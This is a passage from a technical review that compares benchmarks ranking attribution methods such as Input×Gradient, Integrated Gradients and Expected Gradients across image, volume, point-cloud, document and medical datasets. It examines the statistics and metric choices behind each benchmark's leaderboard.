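Each type of data has three datasets and three networks, two of them convolutional and one a transformer. Klein and colleagues count every combination of method, metric, dataset and network, which gives 2,700 for images, 2,700 for volumes and 2,160 for point clouds, or 7,560 in all. The numbers differ because three methods work only on transformers and another three don't run on point clouds. For each combination, they scored the maps of 50 inputs. They then ranked the methods separately for each type of data:

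1. Put the scores on a standard scale and take the median over the inputs.
2. Average these medians over the datasets and networks.
3. Rank the methods by this average, which gives one ranking per metric.
4. For each criterion, report the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks.

On images, for example, Input×Gradient's ranks on the eleven faithfulness metrics are 3, 14, 3, 7, 7, 8, 5, 8, 15, 4 and 4. The mean is 7.1, the median is 7 and the standard deviation is 3.9. Random ranks from 1 to 17 would have a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 4.9.

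Unlike Meta-Rank, LATEC merges the datasets and networks before ranking but keeps the metrics separate. Its standard deviation therefore measures disagreement between metrics and can't show whether a method does well on one network and badly on another.

### Do the metrics agree more than chance would produce?

For each method, dataset and network, Klein and colleagues tested whether the ranks from one criterion's metrics were significantly closer together than random ranks would be. They used Levene's test, which compares the spread of two sets of numbers. On images, the ranks were significantly closer together in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepSHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for Input×Gradient, DeepLift, Occlusion and ScoreCAM.

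The 27% pass rate may overstate the agreement. The test used a 10% significance level, so random ranks would pass about one time in ten. The figure also averages over the three criteria, weighted by their number of metrics, and the complexity metrics almost always agreed. If they agreed every time, they would account for 15 of the 27 percentage points, and the pass rate for faithfulness and robustness would be about 14%, only slightly better than chance. However, each test used at most eleven ranks, so it could easily miss moderate agreement.

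Agreement between metrics doesn't show that a method is good, either. The metrics agree about KernelSHAP on images largely because nearly all of them rank it badly. Its mean faithfulness rank is 14.3 out of 17.

Klein and colleagues also report that rankings carry over well between datasets and between networks within the same type of data. This seems to contradict Duan and colleagues, who found few strong correlations. The two studies compared different lists of methods, and LATEC's includes some that are reliably poor on images, such as KernelSHAP and LIME, which makes rankings look more alike. Using many metrics may also even out some of the changes that two removal tests would show. Klein and colleagues found exceptions for methods related to Grad-CAM, which varied between networks, and for LRP, which varied between convolutional networks and transformers. LRP was also one of the least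 consistent methods in Duan and colleagues' tests.

### How strong is the case for Expected Gradients?

Klein and colleagues write that Expected Gradients consistently ranks among the top methods for faithfulness and robustness. Its mean ranks support this for images and volumes but not for point clouds:

| | Images | Volumes | Point clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | about 5.7 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
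| Robustness | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Average of all methods | 9 | 9 | 7.5 |

Expected Gradients doesn't have the best mean rank for faithfulness on any type of data. DeepSHAP has a better one on images (4.8), Input×Gradient has the best on volumes (5.8), and LIME has the best on point clouds (5.2). The case for Expected Gradients is that it does fairly well on two criteria, which matters only to people who want both. Input×Gradient, by comparison, has a poor mean rank for robustness on all three types of data.

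The results for volumes also seem to contain duplicates. Three of the eleven faithfulness metrics rank all 17 methods in exactly the same order, so that ranking is counted three times. If we count it once, DeepLift rises from fifth to second, and LRP Attention, which applies LRP to a transformer's attention weights, drops from second to fifth.

### Documents

Saifullah and colleagues tested four transformers on classifying documents, labelling the words in them and answering questions about them. Two of the models use only the text and the order of the words, one also uses the layout, and one uses the text, the layout and the image of the page. For each metric, the researchers ranked the attribution methods in every combination of dataset and model and averaged the ranks.

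The methods that most consistently did best in DocXEval were Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Raw Attention, which uses the attention weights directly. Saliency, Guided Backpropagation, Input×Gradient and DeepLift ranked worst on most metrics, and these four include the methods that Meta-Rank ranks first and third.

Saifullah and colleagues also checked which differences were significant, using a Friedman test followed by corrected pairwise Wilcoxon tests. Many methods with quite different mean ranks were statistically indistinguishable, as were nearly all the methods on two metrics, Monotonicity and Infidelity. Monotonicity gives a map a score of 1 if the model's output rises at every step as features are added and 0 otherwise. A little noise is enough to cause a 0, and most scores were 0. The researchers consider both metrics unsuitable for these models.

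Occlusion leads partly because some of the tests resemble the way it computes its scores. For the metrics that remove features, Saifullah and colleagues used the same groups of features and the same fillings as for the attributions. One of these metrics, Faithfulness Estimation, replaces each word or image patch with its filling and correlates the change in output with the attribution score. Feature Ablation computes its scores by making almost exactly the same replacement, so it should get a nearly perfect result. Occlusion does something similar with a window covering several words. Both methods did much better than the others on this metric. But Raw Attention also ranked near the top on faithfulness without replacing anything, so this advantage doesn't explain the whole ranking.

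### Tumours

Ma and colleagues used scans from 651 patients, 163 of them in the test set, and a network that predicts how long a patient will survive without the cancer returning. They ranked 13 methods on each metric and averaged the ranks within four criteria. Three of the criteria are the same as LATEC's. The fourth, plausibility, measures how well a map matches the relevant anatomy, such as the tumour.

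ScoreCAM had the best mean rank for faithfulness (4.5), followed by Integrated Gradients and DeepLift (both 4.7). Ma and colleagues prefer Integrated Gradients and DeepLift because they were also in the top three for complexity and plausibility. Expected Gradients, which ranked first in LATEC, came first for robustness but second to last for faithfulness.

This is weak evidence about the methods in general. The study used one dataset and one network, so it can't show whether its ranking would hold on another hospital's model. The network is also only moderately accurate, with a concordance index of 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The mean ranks of the 13 methods should add up to 91 for each criterion. They do for three of the four, apart from rounding, but for faithfulness they add up to 76.6. Most likely, some methods tied and each received the best of the places they shared.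 The gap of 0.2 between first and second place could depend on how the researchers handled those ties.

### Where the shared methods stand

The table shows Meta-Rank's places and the other benchmarks' results for faithfulness. The LATEC figures are mean ranks calculated from its published rankings and rounded to whole numbers. Lower numbers are better throughout the table.

| Method | Meta-Rank, place of 8 | LATEC images, of 17 | LATEC volumes, of 17 | LATEC point clouds, of 14 | DocXEval, of 13 | Head-and-neck, mean rank of 13 |
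|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 1 | 7 | 6 | 7 | low | 5.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 9 | 9 | 7 | top four | 4.7 |
| DeepLift | 3 | 7 | 7 | 6 | low | 4.7 |
| Saliency | 4 | 11 | 10 | 8 | low | 8.4 |
| LRP | 5 | 12 | 13 | 9 | – | – |
| Guided Backpropagation | 6 | 9 | 7 | 5 | low | 5.0 |
| Expected Gradients | – | 6 | 7 | 8 | below top four | 7.7 |
| DeepSHAP | – | 5 | 9 | 8 | below top four | 7.2 |
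| Occlusion | – | 9 | 11 | 8 | top four | 6.1 |
| KernelSHAP | – | 14 | 9 | 7 | below top four | 5.6 |
| LIME | – | 15 | 9 | 5 | below top four | 5.7 |

DocXEval uses the name GradientSHAP for Expected Gradients. It shows mean ranks only in charts, so the column uses the researchers' descriptions instead. "Low" refers to most of the 17 metrics, not just faithfulness.

No method does well everywhere. Integrated Gradients comes closest, but it is only average on LATEC's images and volumes. Saliency is the most consistently weak, never ranking above the middle of the list. KernelSHAP is hard to place because it does very badly on LATEC's images, yet it was ahead of Saliency and close behind LRP in Wickstrøm and colleagues' average over 18 test settings.

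### Entrants and combining rules

We can check whether the choice of competitors or the combining rule explains the differences between Meta-Rank and LATEC, because Klein and colleagues published the ranking for each metric. Suppose we keep only the six methods that both benchmarks include and rank them again on each of the eleven faithfulness metrics for images. We can then combine these rankings by average rank or with Meta-Rank's log-odds, treating the metrics as test cases:

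| Method | Meta-Rank, place among the six | LATEC images, average rank | LATEC images, log-odds score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 1 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| DeepLift | 3 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Saliency | 4 | 4.2 | −0.5 |
| LRP | 5 | 5.1 | −1.3 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 6 | 3.5 | 0.0 |

The two rules give the same order, with Input×Gradient and DeepLift almost level at the top. Removing the other eleven methods also leaves the order of these six essentially unchanged. So neither the rule nor which other methods are included explains much of the disagreement between the leaderboards, except that Meta-Rank can't rank Expected Gradients first because it doesn't include it.

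The two benchmarks rank different methods first, but both put Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift in the top three of the six. The Spearman correlation between the two orders is about 0.7, and random orders of six methods would agree this well less than one time in ten. This agreement modestly supports Meta-Rank's top three, because LATEC uses a wider range of metrics and mostly different networks.

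### Metrics

LATEC also shows the effect of the metric alone, because it uses the same maps and networks for every metric within each type of data. On images, DeepLift ranks second under Deletion but 14th under ROAD, which fills in the removed pixels. Input×Gradient drops from fifth to 15th. Relying on ROAD instead of Deletion would therefore nearly reverse a benchmark's conclusion about these two methods.

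Integrated Gradients, Saliency, DeepLift, Input×Gradient and LRP rank 12th to 16th of 17 under ROAD. The top three methods, LRP Attention, Attention Rollout and ScoreCAM, all produce coarse maps, which fits Song and colleagues' finding that blurring a map usually improves its ROAD score. The rankings also partly fit the idea that plain removal favours methods whose formulas include the size of the change to a pixel. Input×Gradient and DeepLift fall many places from Deletion to ROAD, which fills in removed pixels differently, as predicted. But Integrated Gradients ranks only 14th under Deletion and 12th under ROAD, so plain removal gives it no such advantage.

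### Data and architecture

The effect of the data type is harder to isolate because the networks also change with the type of data. LIME has one of the two worst mean ranks for faithfulness on images but the best on point clouds. Klein and colleagues attribute this to point clouds having far fewer features, which makes it easier for LIME to fit a simple model to the network's behaviour. Agreement with Meta-Rank on the six shared methods also weakens as the data become less like photographs. The correlation is about 0.4 for volumes and zero for point clouds, mainly because Guided Backpropagation moves up to second and first place, respectively.

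Klein and colleagues released all 378,000 scores, which could be used to learn more about the effect of architecture than the published leaderboards show. Their image datasets include the same pictures tested on two convolutional networks and a transformer, so anyone could compute a separate leaderboard for each network and see whether Input×Gradient does worse on the transformer.

The largest conflict is over Input×Gradient, which Meta-Rank and DocXEval rank differently, and it is also the hardest to explain. DocXEval differs from Meta-Rank in its data, architecture and metrics. It also sums scores within each word or image patch, whereas Meta-Rank ranks single pixels. DocXEval replaces removed inputs differently too. For each model, Saifullah and colleagues chose the replacement that disturbed it least, such as a mask token for words or an average image for the page.

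That choice may have hurt Input×Gradient. Multiplying by the input amounts to measuring the change from zero, so its scores don't match what the test removes. Integrated Gradients used the chosen fillings as its reference and ranked well, as expected. DeepLift used them too but still ranked near the bottom, perhaps because its rules for passing scores back work poorly on transformers. Klein and colleagues describe a similar problem with LRP, whose scores no longer add up properly on transformers. Testing the same methods on a convolutional network and a transformer, with several fillings for each, would distinguish between these explanations.

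### Should benchmarks publish the variation between methods?

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, ask benchmark creators to report how much a result changes when the attribution method changes. They are discussing leaderboards that rank networks, where researchers often use one attribution method to draw general conclusions about how stable a network's explanations are.

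They trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and compared the attribution maps from before and after fine-tuning, the stage in which all the layers are trained. They used only the 2,430 images that every network had classified correctly at both stages. The score is the area that both maps mark as important, divided by the area that either map marks:

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
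| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks most stable with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 is last with both, although Elangovan and Ting call the change a complete reversal. InceptionV3's lead with LayerCAM depends heavily on weighting, and shrinks from 0.078 to about 0.02 if every image counts equally. The researchers gave rare diseases more weight, so tuberculosis, which makes up only 4% of the test images, accounts for 53% of the score.

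They propose that benchmarks subtract the variance of a network's score across attribution methods from its mean score. They say this puts DenseNet201 first, but applying the formula to the figures above gives InceptionV3 0.705 and DenseNet201 0.694. The variance is too small to change the order, because squaring turns differences of a few hundredths into a few thousandths. Subtracting the standard deviation would put DenseNet201 first, but with only two methods that is the same as taking the lower of the two scores.

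The strongest objection is that attribution methods measure different things, so we should expect them to disagree and can learn from it. Elangovan and Ting partly accept this but argue that it helps their case, because a result from one method then can't support a general claim about a network. They are right, but that is a reason to publish the result for each method, not to subtract points for disagreement. In the two-pixel model, Saliency and Input×Gradient rank the pixels in opposite orders and both are correct, so a penalty would lower the score of a model that has nothing wrong with it.
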